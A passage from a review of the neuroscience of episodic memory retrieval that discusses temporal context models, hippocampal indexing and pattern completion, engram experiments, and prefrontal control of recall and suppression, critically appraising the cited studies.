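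Lohnas and Healey think the strongest remaining competitor is a positional theory, in which people link each word to a place in a sequence or a reading on an internal clock. Nearby words have similar readings, so people confuse them or recall them together, and a suitable clock can produce this effect over seconds or months. Howard and Kahana point out that an internal clock runs the same way whatever the person is doing, whereas in their model events drive the drift. If their model is right, repeating the task that came just before a word should help people recall the word, but it should not help if a clock is the only cue.

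Much of the behavioural evidence fits more than one theory. For example, Stern, Katz and Sadeh (2020), in *Explicit Sequence Memory in Recall of Temporally-structured Episodes*, showed people pairs of words they had just recalled one after the other and asked which had come first on the list. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people scored 0.81 for pairs that had been neighbours on the list and 0.64 for pairs that had not. They could have scored higher on neighbours because those words shared a context or because they had linked the words directly.

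### Looking for the old context in the brain

If recalling a word restores its context, brain activity during recall should resemble the activity from when the person studied the word and its neighbours. The earlier neighbours are the most informative. For example, a person might study "coat", "pencil" and "monkey" in that order, then recall "pencil". Activity caused by reading "pencil" might have lingered while they read "monkey", so a resemblance to the activity during "monkey" could come from the word "pencil" alone. That lingering activity can't explain a resemblance to the activity during "coat", because the person hadn't read "pencil" yet.

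In 2011 Jeremy Manning and colleagues tested this with electrodes on or inside the brains of people with epilepsy. Lohnas and Healey report that the pattern of electrical rhythms changed slowly as people studied the list. When someone recalled a word, the pattern resembled the one recorded when they studied that word and, to a lesser degree, the ones recorded for its neighbours on both sides. If the slow change had been only noise, the pattern at recall should have looked most like those from the end of the list, which were the most recent. People whose earlier patterns returned more strongly also tended more strongly to recall neighbouring words together. When the researchers analysed each lobe separately, only the temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, showed a significant effect.

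Later recordings from single neurons in the same region gave a similar result for recognition. When people were highly confident that they had seen an item before, the neurons partly returned to the state they were in around the time the person first saw it. This did not happen when people recognised an item with low confidence.

*Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans* (Schreiner and Staudigl, 2020) describes a 2014 study by Yaffe and colleagues, who recorded brain activity while people learned pairs of words and later recalled one word when given the other. At recall, fast rhythms (62 to 100 cycles a second) returned in a similar pattern across the cortex. This is good evidence of reinstatement, but it does not show that a slowly drifting context came back, because the activity could reflect the word pair itself.

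Lohnas and colleagues tested a more specific prediction using scalp electrodes on 170 young adults. The participants studied words while switching between tasks, and their brain activity changed more between two words when a switch separated them. The same larger change reappeared when they recalled the words, as CMR had predicted. The version of CMR in which a switch doesn't disturb temporal context made worse predictions.

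The recordings described so far measure context by how slowly brain activity changes. But if people silently repeat "coat" and "pencil" while they read "monkey", activity will change slowly and be similar for neighbouring words even without any separate context. Kragel, Ezzyat and colleagues (2021), in *Distinct cortical systems reinstate the content and context of episodic memories*, tried to avoid this problem by decoding a word's position on the list from brain activity, whichever list it came from.

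Researchers recorded brain activity from 69 people with epilepsy who studied lists of 12 words. Each list had four words from each of three categories, such as zoo animals or weather. After 20 seconds of arithmetic, the patients recalled 31% of the words on average. The researchers trained one statistical model to predict brain activity from a word's category and another to predict it from the word's position in the list. They could then use these models to infer the most likely category or position from new brain activity.

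The researchers compared two networks in the cortex. The posterior medial network is mostly towards the back of the brain and includes areas near the hippocampus. The anterior temporal network centres on the front of the temporal lobe. During study, activity in both networks carried information about position and category. In the last second before patients said a word, however, the researchers could decode its position only from the posterior medial network, between about 600 and 400 milliseconds beforehand. They could decode its category from both networks, but better from the anterior temporal one. Using more electrodes still did not reveal a position signal in the anterior temporal network, and leaving out electrodes near the source of the patients' seizures gave much the same results.

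Patients with stronger reinstatement of position tended to recall neighbouring words together, while those with stronger reinstatement of category in the anterior temporal network tended to group words by meaning. Kragel and colleagues therefore suggest that meaning can guide recall without temporal context, which counts against theories in which context is always the main cue.

Their method largely rules out silent repetition of particular words, but it makes the result harder to connect with the temporal context model. In that model, the fifth words of two lists share little context, because different words came before them. A signal for "fifth" that is the same across lists fits a positional theory at least as well. The signal could also partly reflect attention fading as a list goes on, since the patients recalled 49% of first words.

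It is also unclear whether the restored activity helps people recall the next word or just accompanies recall. The correlation between reinstatement of position and recalling neighbours together was 0.26, so differences in reinstatement account for about 7% of the variation between patients in recalling neighbours together. Kragel and colleagues propose stimulating the brain during recall to see whether this makes people more likely to remember words from a particular context.

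## How does the hippocampus rebuild an episode from a part of it?

A fragment of an event, such as a red umbrella, can bring back the rest of it. The usual explanation is that the cortex stores the parts of the event and the hippocampus links them. The temporal context model and competing models describe which memories cue which, but they don't explain how the brain recovers the rest of an event from a fragment.

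When the woman at the bus stop met Martin, some cells in her cortex responded to the umbrella, others to his face and others to his name. *Temporal Flexibility of Systems Consolidation and the Synaptic Occupancy/Reset Theory (SORT)* explains that the cortex is too sparsely connected to link such cells quickly. But they all send signals through several stages to the hippocampus, where a small set of cells fired at the same moment. The connections between this set and the active cortical cells then strengthened. When she sees the umbrella again, the cortical cells that respond to it reactivate the hippocampal set, which reactivates the cells for his face and name.

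Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed this account in the mid-1980s as hippocampal indexing theory. In the strict version, which *The Medial Prefrontal Cortex and Fear Memory* describes, the hippocampus stores no content, only the locations of the cortical cells that were active together. Chickadees, small birds that hide food and return for it later, may provide a natural example. According to *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus*, researchers recorded a distinctive "barcode" of hippocampal activity as the birds formed a memory, and the researchers suggested that it serves as an index.

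### How a network fills in a pattern

In 1971, David Marr worked out how a network of this kind could complete a memory. *Memory, modelling and Marr* (Willshaw, Dayan and Morris, 2015) explains his model. Marr thought that the hippocampus records events during the day and passes them to the cortex overnight, when no new experience interferes. He assumed that it could store at most one event a second, or about 100,000 a day, and asked what kind of network could hold that many and recall any one of them from a part of it.

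In his model, signals pass from an input layer in the cortex through a middle layer to an output layer in the hippocampus. A connection strengthens when the cells it joins fire together. Each event activates about 200 of the 100,000 cells in the output layer. If a cue activates only some of those 200, the connections among the output cells activate the rest.

The same process works with a pattern of six cells, A to F, each linked to the other five. Suppose a cell fires when it receives signals from at least three active cells, and the umbrella activates A, B and C. Cells D, E and F each receive three signals, so they fire too and complete the pattern. Each cell now receives five signals, enough to keep the pattern active even if the umbrella disappears.

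A second memory could consist of A, B and four other cells. Those four receive signals only from A and B, so they stay silent. With a threshold of two, they would also fire and the memories would merge, while with a threshold of four, the umbrella would bring back nothing. Marr's model therefore needed other cells to adjust the threshold during recall, which he called "suitable juggling".

Marr also assumed that the completed pattern travels back to the cortex, but he never published an explanation of how. Rolls's *Hippocampal Discoveries* describes a later solution. The connections from the hippocampus back to the cortex are also active during the original event, and they strengthen wherever they reach an active cortical cell. The completed hippocampal pattern can then reactivate those cells.

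### Keeping similar events apart

Neuroscientists now usually identify Marr's output layer with CA3, a region of the hippocampus whose cells have many connections with one another. *A quantitative theory of the functions of the hippocampal CA3 network* argues that these connections let CA3 recall a whole event from a partial cue.

Completion fails if memories overlap too much. If the woman's meetings with Martin and Peter had shared cells A, B and C, a cue that activated only those three would have brought back memories of both men. The dentate gyrus, which sends signals to CA3, may prevent this. Few of its many cells fire at once, and each contacts only a few cells in CA3. Two similar meetings can therefore produce quite different patterns in CA3, an effect called pattern separation.

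But separation could also interfere with recall. A red umbrella in a supermarket differs from the same umbrella at a bus stop, so the dentate gyrus might give it a new pattern when the woman needs the old one. One proposed solution is that the dentate gyrus mainly drives CA3 during learning, while during recall the cue reaches CA3 directly from the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway between the cortex and the hippocampus.

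The hippocampus may also keep single events from overwriting general knowledge. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued in 1995 that one network can't both learn quickly from one event and build up reliable knowledge from many. A network might learn slowly, from thousands of examples, that birds fly. If it then learns about penguins through a few large changes to the same connections, it may start to treat robins as flightless. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly stores each event in its own pattern, while the cortex changes slowly and picks up what many events have in common.

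Norman and O'Reilly used a computer model to apply this division to recognition. The hippocampal part recalls details of what a person studied. The cortical part produces a single measure of how familiar an item is but can't recall anything, which may be why a face can seem familiar when no name or place comes to mind. The cortex can sometimes learn quickly, though. Rats with hippocampal damage can quickly learn new associations that fit something they already know well.

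### Damaging or silencing the hippocampus

The best-known evidence that the hippocampus is necessary for forming new long-term memories comes from Henry Molaison, long known as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of each of his temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. Afterwards he could keep information in mind for a few minutes but could not form new long-term memories. The surgeon had also removed tissue around the hippocampus, so this case alone can't show which damage caused his memory loss.

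*CA2/3-dependent stability of frontal mnemonic representations predict episodic deficits in human amnesia* (Miller, Hickling and colleagues, 2025) reports on 18 patients with more limited damage, who had lost memory after a rare inflammation of the brain. On average, their CA3 and its small neighbour CA2, which the researchers measured together, were 41% smaller than in 18 matched healthy people. CA1, the next region along, was 18% smaller, and the scans showed no significant loss elsewhere in the brain.

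Everyone described three personal events from roughly the previous five years. The patients gave fewer episodic details than the healthy group but just as much general information. Poor encoding can't explain the loss, because the patients had experienced all three events before they fell ill, when their hippocampus was still healthy.

Participants then recalled each event repeatedly in a brain scanner. In the patients, activity in parts of the right frontal and parietal cortex varied more from one recall of the same event to the next. People with more stable activity in the two frontal areas also recalled more episodic details. This fits the idea that the cortex needs the hippocampus to return to the same pattern each time.

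People with a smaller CA2/3 also recalled fewer episodic details, whereas the size of CA1 did not predict recall. But this analysis combined patients and healthy people, and the patients had both a smaller CA2/3 and worse memory. This difference between the groups may partly explain the result, so the result is weak evidence that CA3 in particular completes memories.

Experiments on rodents can go further, because researchers can switch chosen cells on and off. To find cells that form part of an engram, the physical trace that an experience leaves in the brain, researchers genetically tag neurons that are active during an experience, such as a mouse getting a mild shock in a box. The tag makes the neurons respond to light, so researchers can later control them through an optical fibre.

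According to *Engram neurons*, silencing tagged hippocampal cells impairs recall and reduces reactivation of the cortical cells that were active during the original experience. Activating tagged cells in the dentate gyrus increases this reactivation, and in some experiments it makes mice freeze in fear in a box where nothing bad has happened to them. These results are the strongest evidence for indexing, because they show that hippocampal activity causes cortical activity to return. However, freezing shows only that the mouse is afraid, not that it remembers a particular event with its time and circumstances.

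These experiments also don't show that the index is free of content. Tanaka and McHugh (2018), in *The Hippocampal Engram as a Memory Index*, contrast indexing with the older theory that the hippocampus provides a map of space to which memories are attached. They try to reconcile the two theories and report that some CA1 cells reliably signal which environment an animal is in. An index in the strict sense would only point to a memory's content, so cells that also carried some of that content would not fit the definition.

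### Which part of the memory returns first?

If the hippocampus restores activity in the cortex, the hippocampus's own earlier activity should return first. Pacheco Estefan, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated representational reinstatement in the human hippocampus and lateral temporal cortex*, tested this by recording from both areas at once in 11 people with epilepsy. The patients used a joystick to explore a virtual maze and saw 40 pictures on the walls of its rooms. They later saw these pictures among 40 new ones and judged which were familiar. Half the old pictures were in their original place and half in a different room.

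In the first half-second after a picture appeared, hippocampal activity resembled the activity from when the patient first saw it, but only if the picture was in its original room. A different picture in the same room did not produce the effect. In the lateral temporal cortex, on the outer side of the temporal lobe, activity specific to the picture returned about one to three seconds after the picture appeared, whichever room it was in. When the effect was stronger in the hippocampus, it tended to be stronger in the cortex too.

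The order of activity is what indexing theory predicts, but it doesn't prove that the earlier activity caused the later activity. Patients recognised pictures equally well in the original room and in a different one, so there is no sign that the early hippocampal activity helped them. The researchers left out patients whose seizures began in the hippocampus, which reduced the main hippocampal analysis to eight people.

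### Separate cells for pictures and questions

Recordings of whole regions can't show whether a single cell represents a picture, its context or the combination. For *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 individual neurons in the hippocampus and nearby areas of 16 people with epilepsy. On each trial, patients read a question such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", saw two pictures one after the other, and chose the one that best answered it. Each session used five questions and four pictures.

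"Context" in this study therefore means the task a person was doing, not a room, a mood or anything else in the background. Bausch and colleagues sorted the neurons by what changed their firing while a picture was on the screen:

| What affected the neuron's firing | Number of neurons |
|---|---|
| The picture | 597 |
| The question | 200 |
| A specific combination of picture and question | 50 |

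The groups overlap. Under the researchers' strict statistical test, chance alone would produce only about three neurons in each. One neuron responded to a picture of a biscuit whatever the question was. Another responded to every picture after the question "Older?", and a third responded to a train only when the patient had to judge which image was brighter.

Most neurons in the first two groups responded only to the picture or only to the question, but 73 responded to both, about twice as many as expected if the two responses were unrelated. The overlap was greatest in the hippocampus, where 21% of picture neurons also responded to the question, compared with 7% of other neurons.

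A computer program could identify the question from the pooled activity of question neurons about 87% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Its accuracy was still 76% when the researchers trained it on some pictures and tested it on others, so the signal for a question was largely the same across pictures. The activity that occurred when patients read the question also returned while they looked at the pictures.

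Bausch and colleagues also found that when a picture neuron in the entorhinal cortex fired, question neurons in the hippocampus tended to fire about 40 milliseconds later. This pattern was absent before the task, appeared during it and continued afterwards. The researchers suggest that the task strengthened connections between the cells. On this account, reading a question makes its neurons easier to activate, and a picture then triggers them, completing the memory of which task goes with which picture.

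The evidence for this link is much thinner than the evidence for the two kinds of cell. It comes from 40 pairs of neurons in four patients, and only two of those patients had sessions in which the delay was significant by itself. The researchers also didn't disrupt any neurons, but they propose using electrical stimulation to test whether question neurons help people answer correctly.

If the brain used separate codes for people and places, it would need only 2,000 groups of cells to represent 1,000 of each, whereas a different group for every combination would require a million. Separate codes would also make it easy to recognise a friend in a new restaurant. But if a person recalls two dinners at once, separate codes for the two friends and two restaurants don't show who was where. The brain has to link each friend to the right restaurant, either through strengthened connections between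 the cells or through a few cells that respond to the combination.

In rodents, hippocampal cells often respond to such combinations, for instance to an object only when it's in a particular place. Bausch and colleagues suggest that the human brain relies more on separate codes, which would make it easier to apply knowledge in new situations. But the difference may come from the tasks, since rodents usually explore physical spaces, while these patients answered questions on a laptop. Each combination of picture and question came up about 30 times in a session, so the study can't show how the brain represents an event that happens only once.

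*Nature* published the referees' comments as a *Peer Review File*, and several of their objections still apply. The question "Bigger?" may direct attention to an object's size, so a "context" neuron might simply respond to size. Bausch and colleagues reply that these neurons already distinguished between the questions before any picture appeared. One referee pointed out that the researchers had chosen pictures because they triggered strong responses in particular neurons. Finding 597 picture neurons and 200 context neurons therefore doesn't show that picture neurons are three times as common. The electrodes also couldn't show whether hippocampal cells were in CA3, CA1 or the dentate gyrus, so the study doesn't test the roles proposed for those regions.

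### Does the brain store context separately?

In *Context in memory is reconstructed, not encoded*, Easton, Horner and colleagues (2024) argue that nothing counts as context until someone tries to remember. Suppose a friend spills a drink on you at the cinema. If someone later asks when you last had a drink spilled on you, the film is context. If they ask what you last saw at that cinema, the film is the answer and the spilled drink is context. You might also remember the evening as "just before the Queen died", although you could not have stored that description at the time.

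They accept that people store all the elements of an event, including how they feel and where they are. They object to theories in which the brain labels some of these elements as context from the start and processes them separately. On their account, the divers in Godden and Baddeley's experiment stored the cold and their altered breathing alongside the words, and each of these could later serve as a cue.

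They also cite experiments in which damage to the postrhinal cortex, which corresponds to the parahippocampal cortex in people, made rats worse at remembering which surroundings an object belonged in. But the rats did no worse on a harder task in which they also had to remember where in those surroundings the object had been. If this area handled all context, the damage should have impaired performance on both tasks.

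*When items become context* reports six experiments that tested the theory, with about 42 people in each. Participants saw objects on top of background scenes and later judged whether they had seen each scene before. In the first three experiments, they said "yes" more often when the original object was there, so an object could act as context for a scene, just as scenes acted as context for objects in earlier studies. But with the original object there, people also said "yes" more often to new scenes that resembled the old ones, so the object did not simply make their memory more accurate.

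The effect was not significant in two further experiments, in which people concentrated on the scenes during study and the objects were irrelevant. It returned when the objects were larger than the scenes. What becomes context therefore depends on the question at recall, but its effectiveness as a cue still depends on what the person took in during study.

The example of the Queen's death doesn't count against the temporal context model either, because a person can store a mental state before the event and later describe it as "just before the Queen died". The neurons that responded to questions in Bausch and colleagues' study also show that the brain can represent a task separately from pictures during an event. However, the patients had to pay attention to the question, so Easton and colleagues could reply that the question was part of what the patients were doing and not context.

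### Do old memories still need the hippocampus?

Marr's idea of overnight transfer developed into the theory of systems consolidation, in which the cortex gradually takes over a memory until the person can recall it without the hippocampus. If this theory is correct, hippocampal damage should affect recent memories more than old ones. Researchers found this pattern in some patients, including H.M. in early tests.

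Supporters of a rival theory, contextual binding, think that a person always needs the hippocampus to recall an event in detail. They point out that later tests found H.M. severely impaired at describing particular events from any period of his life, while his general knowledge was better preserved. The loss of detail in Miller and colleagues' patients also fits this theory. But in some versions of systems consolidation, the process can take decades, so losing memories from the previous five years doesn't rule those versions out.

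The theories also explain forgetting differently. Sleep after learning slows forgetting. Consolidation theory explains this by the cortex strengthening memories during sleep, and contextual binding theory by the sleeper having few new experiences that could interfere. Sleep before learning also helps. Contextual binding explains this as less interference from earlier events, but consolidation during that sleep can't strengthen a memory that hasn't formed yet. A defender of consolidation could reply that rested people learn better.

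An experiment on mice by Inbal Goshen and colleagues gave some support to both sides. As *Competitive Trace Theory* describes, briefly silencing CA1 with light impaired memories that were several weeks old, so the mice were still using the hippocampus to recall them. When the researchers silenced CA1 for longer, the mice could recall the memories. Goshen and colleagues suggest that other areas, such as the anterior cingulate cortex, can take over given enough time. The cortex may therefore be able to support an old memory without the hippocampus, even though the brain normally uses the hippocampus to retrieve it.

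## What does the prefrontal cortex do during retrieval?

The prefrontal cortex plays a large part in what psychologists call retrieval control, which means directing a memory search towards a goal, choosing among competing memories and checking what comes back. When the woman sees a red umbrella in the supermarket, her hippocampus may bring back the meeting with Martin, but the umbrella may also remind her of Peter, or of an umbrella she once left on a train. She has to keep trying for a name, think of better cues, reject the wrong man and decide whether "Martin" is right.

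Researchers have linked the different jobs involved in retrieval control to particular areas of the prefrontal cortex. The dorsolateral part is on the upper outer side of each frontal lobe, and the ventrolateral part is below it. The orbital part is above the eyes, the medial part is on the inner surface between the two halves of the brain, and the frontal pole is at the very front.

| Job | Example | Main prefrontal areas |
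|---|---|---|
| Holding the goal | She keeps trying to recall the man's name | Dorsolateral, ventrolateral, frontal pole |
| Building cues | She thinks back to places where she meets neighbours | Front of the left ventrolateral part |
| Selecting among competitors | She settles on Martin and drops Peter | Middle of the left ventrolateral part |
| Checking source and plausibility | She asks herself whether they met last month or last year | Dorsolateral for time and source, orbital and lower medial for plausibility |
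| Stopping unwanted recall | She avoids thinking about an argument she had that day | Dorsolateral, mainly on the right |

The table simplifies the evidence. Several areas do more than one job, and Rubin, Schwarb and colleagues (2017) argue in *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* that even the roles of the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex are not clearly separate.

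### What frontal damage does to memory

People with frontal damage may do well or badly on a memory test, depending on how much help the test gives them. In 1995 Mark Wheeler, Donald Stuss and Endel Tulving pooled earlier studies and found that frontal damage impaired free recall most and recognition least. Jin and Maren (2015), in *Prefrontal-Hippocampal Interactions in Memory and Emotion*, describe a similar pattern in which patients can usually tell that something is familiar but have trouble recalling its circumstances, remembering when it happened or separating it from similar memories.

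Free recall may suffer most because people have to come up with their own cues. Felicia Gershberg and Arthur Shimamura found in 1995 that patients with frontal damage were less likely than healthy people to group words by category, and that the patients recalled more when the experimenters pointed out the categories. Like the pupils in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, these patients had words in memory that they could not recall without help.

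Frontal damage also affects source memory, memory for where, when or from whom a person learned something. In 1989 Jeri Janowsky, Shimamura and Larry Squire taught people obscure facts and tested them about a week later. Patients with frontal damage recalled about as many facts as healthy people but more often forgot that they had learned the facts in the experiment.

Hippocampal damage usually causes a different problem from frontal damage. Someone with severe amnesia may not recognise a doctor they met that morning, and reminders rarely help them remember the meeting. A patient with frontal damage will probably recognise the doctor but may be unsure which day they met. People with amnesia also have poor source memory, so the contrast is not absolute.

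Some patients with frontal damage confabulate, meaning they report false memories without intending to deceive. In 1989 the psychologist Morris Moscovitch described a man, H.W., who said he had been married for about four months, when he had been married for more than 30 years. H.W. also said, correctly, that he had four children. When Moscovitch asked how that was possible after four months, H.W. answered that they were adopted. He agreed that this sounded strange but did not correct himself.

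Moscovitch proposes that cues still bring memories back automatically in such patients, but the patients no longer check the results properly. This fits with many confabulations containing real memories set in the wrong place or time. Confabulation most often follows damage to the orbital and lower medial prefrontal cortex. A common cause of this damage is a burst artery that also supplies the basal forebrain, a neighbouring region with strong connections to the hippocampus, so it is hard to say how much of the problem comes from the prefrontal cortex alone.

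Poor recall after frontal damage may also begin at encoding. In *Memory Contextualization*, Zhang, van Ast and colleagues scanned students as they imagined faces in various scenes, without telling them that a memory test would follow. The 21 students in the final analysis recognised faces better against the original scene than against a different one. This benefit was larger in students whose left inferior frontal gyrus, part of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, worked more closely with face and place areas during study. A patient who learns a list after a frontal injury may therefore store weaker links between the words and their context. Tests of memory for events from before the injury avoid this problem, but most of the list-learning experiments used new material.

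### Getting ready to remember

The same umbrella might remind the woman of Martin if she is trying to remember a name, and of the weather if she isn't. Tulving used the term "retrieval mode" for the mental state of keeping the goal of remembering in mind. Tarder-Stoll, Jayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic internal states shape memory retrieval*, think this state can begin before any cue appears, and that it depends on intention, attention and the level of acetylcholine in the hippocampus.

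Acetylcholine is a chemical that changes how brain cells respond to one another. High levels in the hippocampus favour taking in new information, while low levels favour recall by giving more influence to the connections that complete a stored pattern. On this account, a good cue can fail because it arrives when acetylcholine levels in the hippocampus are high.

In 2000 Martin Lepage, Tulving and colleagues compared brain scans from several experiments to find areas involved in retrieval mode, which would be active whenever people tried to remember, whether or not they succeeded. Most of the areas they found were in the frontal lobes, including both frontal poles. But trying to remember also takes effort and concentration, and the researchers could not fully separate the effects of these from those of having the goal of remembering.

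### Choosing between memories

Several memories may compete once a search is under way. David Badre, Anthony Wagner and colleagues studied this in 2005 by scanning people's brains while they chose which of several words went best with another word. Matching "candle" with "flame" is easy, but matching it with "halo" takes more searching because the link is weaker. On some trials, people had to match words by one feature, such as colour, and ignore a word that was more closely related overall.

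The front of the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when the link between the words was weak. The middle part was more active when the options competed more strongly, including when people had to ignore a closely related word. Badre and Wagner concluded that the front part helps people search for information that doesn't come to mind by itself, and that the middle part selects from what has come to mind.

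A scan can show that an area is active during selection, but not that people need it to select. To test whether they do, Sharon Thompson-Schill and colleagues asked patients with frontal damage to say a verb for each noun in a 1998 study. "Scissors" almost always suggests "cut", while "rope" could suggest "tie", "pull" or "climb". Patients with damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus had particular trouble with nouns that suggest several verbs. Both experiments concern semantic memory, so they do not show that the same area selects between episodes.

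In *Partially overlapping spatial environments trigger reinstatement in hippocampus* (2021), people recalled locations in three environments that shared some landmarks. The results suggest that activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex helped strengthen hippocampal patterns for landmarks found in only one environment. If so, the prefrontal cortex favoured distinctive cues, which fits Nairne's account.

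### Working out when something happened

Checking a memory often involves deciding when the event took place. *Brain representations of space and time in episodic memory* (Torres-Morales and Cansino, 2023) combined 19 brain-imaging experiments on memory for time, with 264 participants in all. In a typical task, people saw two words from a list and decided which had appeared more recently. Only one area, in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, was active consistently enough across the experiments to reach significance.

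They also combined 26 experiments on memory for place, with 369 participants, and found seven significant clusters of activity. All were towards the back of the brain or in the temporal lobe, and none were in the prefrontal cortex. So the dorsolateral area seems to be more important for some kinds of context than for others.

The difference may arise because people can picture a place but have to work out a time. To date a holiday, someone might reason that it came after they changed jobs but before their daughter started school. Torres-Morales and Cansino also describe memory for time as inferred. On this reading, the dorsolateral cortex compares and evaluates memories and need not store the times themselves. This fits the trouble patients with frontal damage have remembering the order of events.

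Neither analysis found a significant cluster in the hippocampus, but this is weak evidence against its involvement. The hippocampus is small and lies near an air-filled cavity that distorts scans. People also form memories of the new items in a test, which activates the hippocampus and makes extra activity for old items harder to detect. Even so, four of the experiments on time and nine of those on place reported hippocampal activity.

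### Keeping a memory out of mind

The think/no-think experiment, which Michael Anderson and Collin Green introduced in 2001, tests whether people can deliberately stop a memory from coming back. People first learn pairs of words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". They then repeatedly see the first word of some pairs. For some of these words they have to recall the partner, and for others they have to keep the partner out of mind while looking at the word. The remaining pairs don't appear in this stage and serve as a baseline. At the end, the experimenters test people on every pair.

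People remember the practised pairs best. They remember the suppressed pairs less well than the baseline pairs, even though they have seen cues for the suppressed pairs many times and none for the baseline pairs.

In 2004 Anderson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 people in a brain scanner. When people suppressed a word, the dorsolateral and ventrolateral prefrontal cortex were more active, and the hippocampus less active, than when they recalled one. People whose prefrontal activity rose more also forgot more of the suppressed words. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the prefrontal cortex can stop recall by reducing activity in the hippocampus.

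The lower hippocampal activity doesn't prove this, because recalling a word could have raised activity on the other trials. A 2016 experiment by Justin Hulbert and colleagues, described by Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, provides better evidence. People saw objects between the cue words and later took a surprise memory test for the objects. They remembered an object less well if they had been suppressing words just before and after it. The objects were unrelated to the word pairs, so suppression seems to have interfered with forming new memories in general, as reduced hippocampal activity would. Replacing suppression with another demanding task did not have this effect.

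People can also avoid a memory by thinking of something else, for example by answering "ordeal" with "trial". This causes a similar amount of forgetting but different brain activity. The ventrolateral cortex is more involved, and higher dorsolateral activity goes with higher hippocampal activity instead of lower, presumably because the person is retrieving a substitute. Some researchers therefore doubt that forgetting in the think/no-think task requires direct suppression of the memory. The substitute may instead compete with the original word at the final test.

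The forgetting is not always easy to reproduce. John Bulevich and colleagues failed to find it in three experiments in 2006. A 2021 meta-analysis by Davide Stramaccia and colleagues found a small but reliable effect in healthy people. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that people can make a memory somewhat harder to recall, but poor evidence that they can erase it.

### How the prefrontal cortex could guide the hippocampus

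If the prefrontal cortex controls what the hippocampus retrieves, it needs information about which memories suit the situation and a way to favour them. The neuroscientist Howard Eichenbaum proposed a loop between the two areas that would provide both.

Suppose a rat enters a familiar room. Its hippocampus recognises the room and sends this information to the medial prefrontal cortex. Prefrontal cells have learned from earlier visits which rules apply there. Their activity then influences the hippocampus, so that it retrieves memories that belong to that room rather than conflicting ones from elsewhere.

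The anatomy fits this proposal. In rats, the lower part of the hippocampus has strong direct connections to the medial prefrontal cortex. Signals can return through the nucleus reuniens, a small area in the middle of the brain, or through the entorhinal cortex. Jin and Maren also cite evidence that each region influences the other. Prefrontal damage disturbs the firing of hippocampal cells that respond to particular places, and hippocampal damage disturbs prefrontal activity that normally anticipates what comes next.

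Wanida Navawongse and Eichenbaum tested the return half of the loop in 2013, in an experiment described in *Modeling Contextual Modulation of Memory Associations in the Hippocampus* (Pilly, Howard and Bhattacharyya, 2018). Rats chose between two dishes with different smells, and one dish contained a reward. In one room the reward was always in the dish with one smell, and in a second room it was always in the dish with the other. Both rooms had the same two smells, so a rat had to use the room to decide which memory applied.

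Navawongse and Eichenbaum then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences brain cells, into the medial prefrontal cortex. The rats chose the right dish less often. Their hippocampal cells still responded to particular places but distinguished less sharply between the dishes that mattered in each place. The hippocampus therefore no longer reliably retrieved the memory that went with the room.

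*Prefrontal Pathways Provide Top-Down Control of Memory for Sequences of Events* (2019) reports that rats almost entirely lost their memory for sequences when researchers silenced either of two return routes from the medial prefrontal cortex, one to the nucleus reuniens and the other to the perirhinal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus. The pattern of errors suggested that the route to the nucleus reuniens helps rats hold recent items in mind, and that the route to the perirhinal cortex helps them use temporal context.

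Studies of people also provide some evidence for both halves of the loop. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Prefrontal reinstatement of contextual task demand is predicted by separable hippocampal patterns*, taught people that certain places in a virtual world usually came with certain tasks. When the hippocampus represented the places more distinctly, activity for the likely task returned more strongly in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. In 2020, Juri Minxha and colleagues recorded single neurons in people with epilepsy. Neurons in the medial frontal cortex fired in step with rhythms in the hippocampus when patients judged whether they had seen a picture before, but not when they sorted pictures into categories.

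Neither study disrupted the connection, so neither shows that people need it to remember. Recordings alone also can't easily establish which area is in control. In *Ventral Tegmental Area Dopamine Neural Activity Switches Simultaneously with Rule Representations* (2025), for example, some cells in both the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex of rodents changed their firing when the rule for getting a reward changed.

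Findings from rodents are also hard to apply to humans. Most rodent experiments concern the medial prefrontal cortex, whereas much of the human evidence on selection and suppression concerns the dorsolateral and ventrolateral areas. Rodents have no clear equivalent of the human dorsolateral cortex, so a result from rats cannot show how that area controls recall.

### A disputed direct route

*Projections from neocortex mediate top-down control of memory retrieval* (Rajasethupathy, Sankaran et al., 2015) reported a more direct return route in mice, running from the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, straight to CA3 and CA1 in the hippocampus. When the researchers activated the cingulate cells with light, hippocampal cells responded within about three milliseconds, which suggests that no other cell relayed the signal.

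They then gave mice a mild shock in one box and moved them to a different box the next day. The mice froze there when light activated the route, and stopped freezing when the light went off. Mice that had never been shocked did not freeze. The effect disappeared after the mice spent several days in the original box without shocks, and returned after they were shocked again. The light therefore seemed to bring back a fear memory rather than simply cause fear. Activating the hippocampus directly did not have the same effect.

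Silencing the cingulate cells made mice freeze later and less in the original box. Mice that had learned to fear a tone still reacted normally to it, so the silencing had not made them fearless.

Other researchers looked for this route with several methods and found no direct excitatory connection from the cingulate cortex to the hippocampus. In *No evidence from complementary data sources of a direct glutamatergic projection*, Andrianova, Yanakieva and colleagues (2023) traced connections forwards from the cingulate cortex in 30 mice and backwards from CA1 in ten more. They also used a traditional dye and examined 31 cases in a public atlas of the mouse brain.

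They suspect that the virus in the original study entered nerve fibres that only passed near the injection. When they used a similarly unselective virus, it labelled cells in the cingulate cortex, but also in parts of the thalamus that are not connected to the hippocampus proper. This could explain some of the original images, but does not by itself explain the three-millisecond responses.

The behaviour of the mice is easier to reconcile with the missing direct route. The cingulate cells may have reached the hippocampus indirectly, or the light may have activated fibres on their way somewhere else. Eichenbaum's proposal does not require a direct route, because his loop already includes indirect routes back to the hippocampus.

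### When animals manage without it

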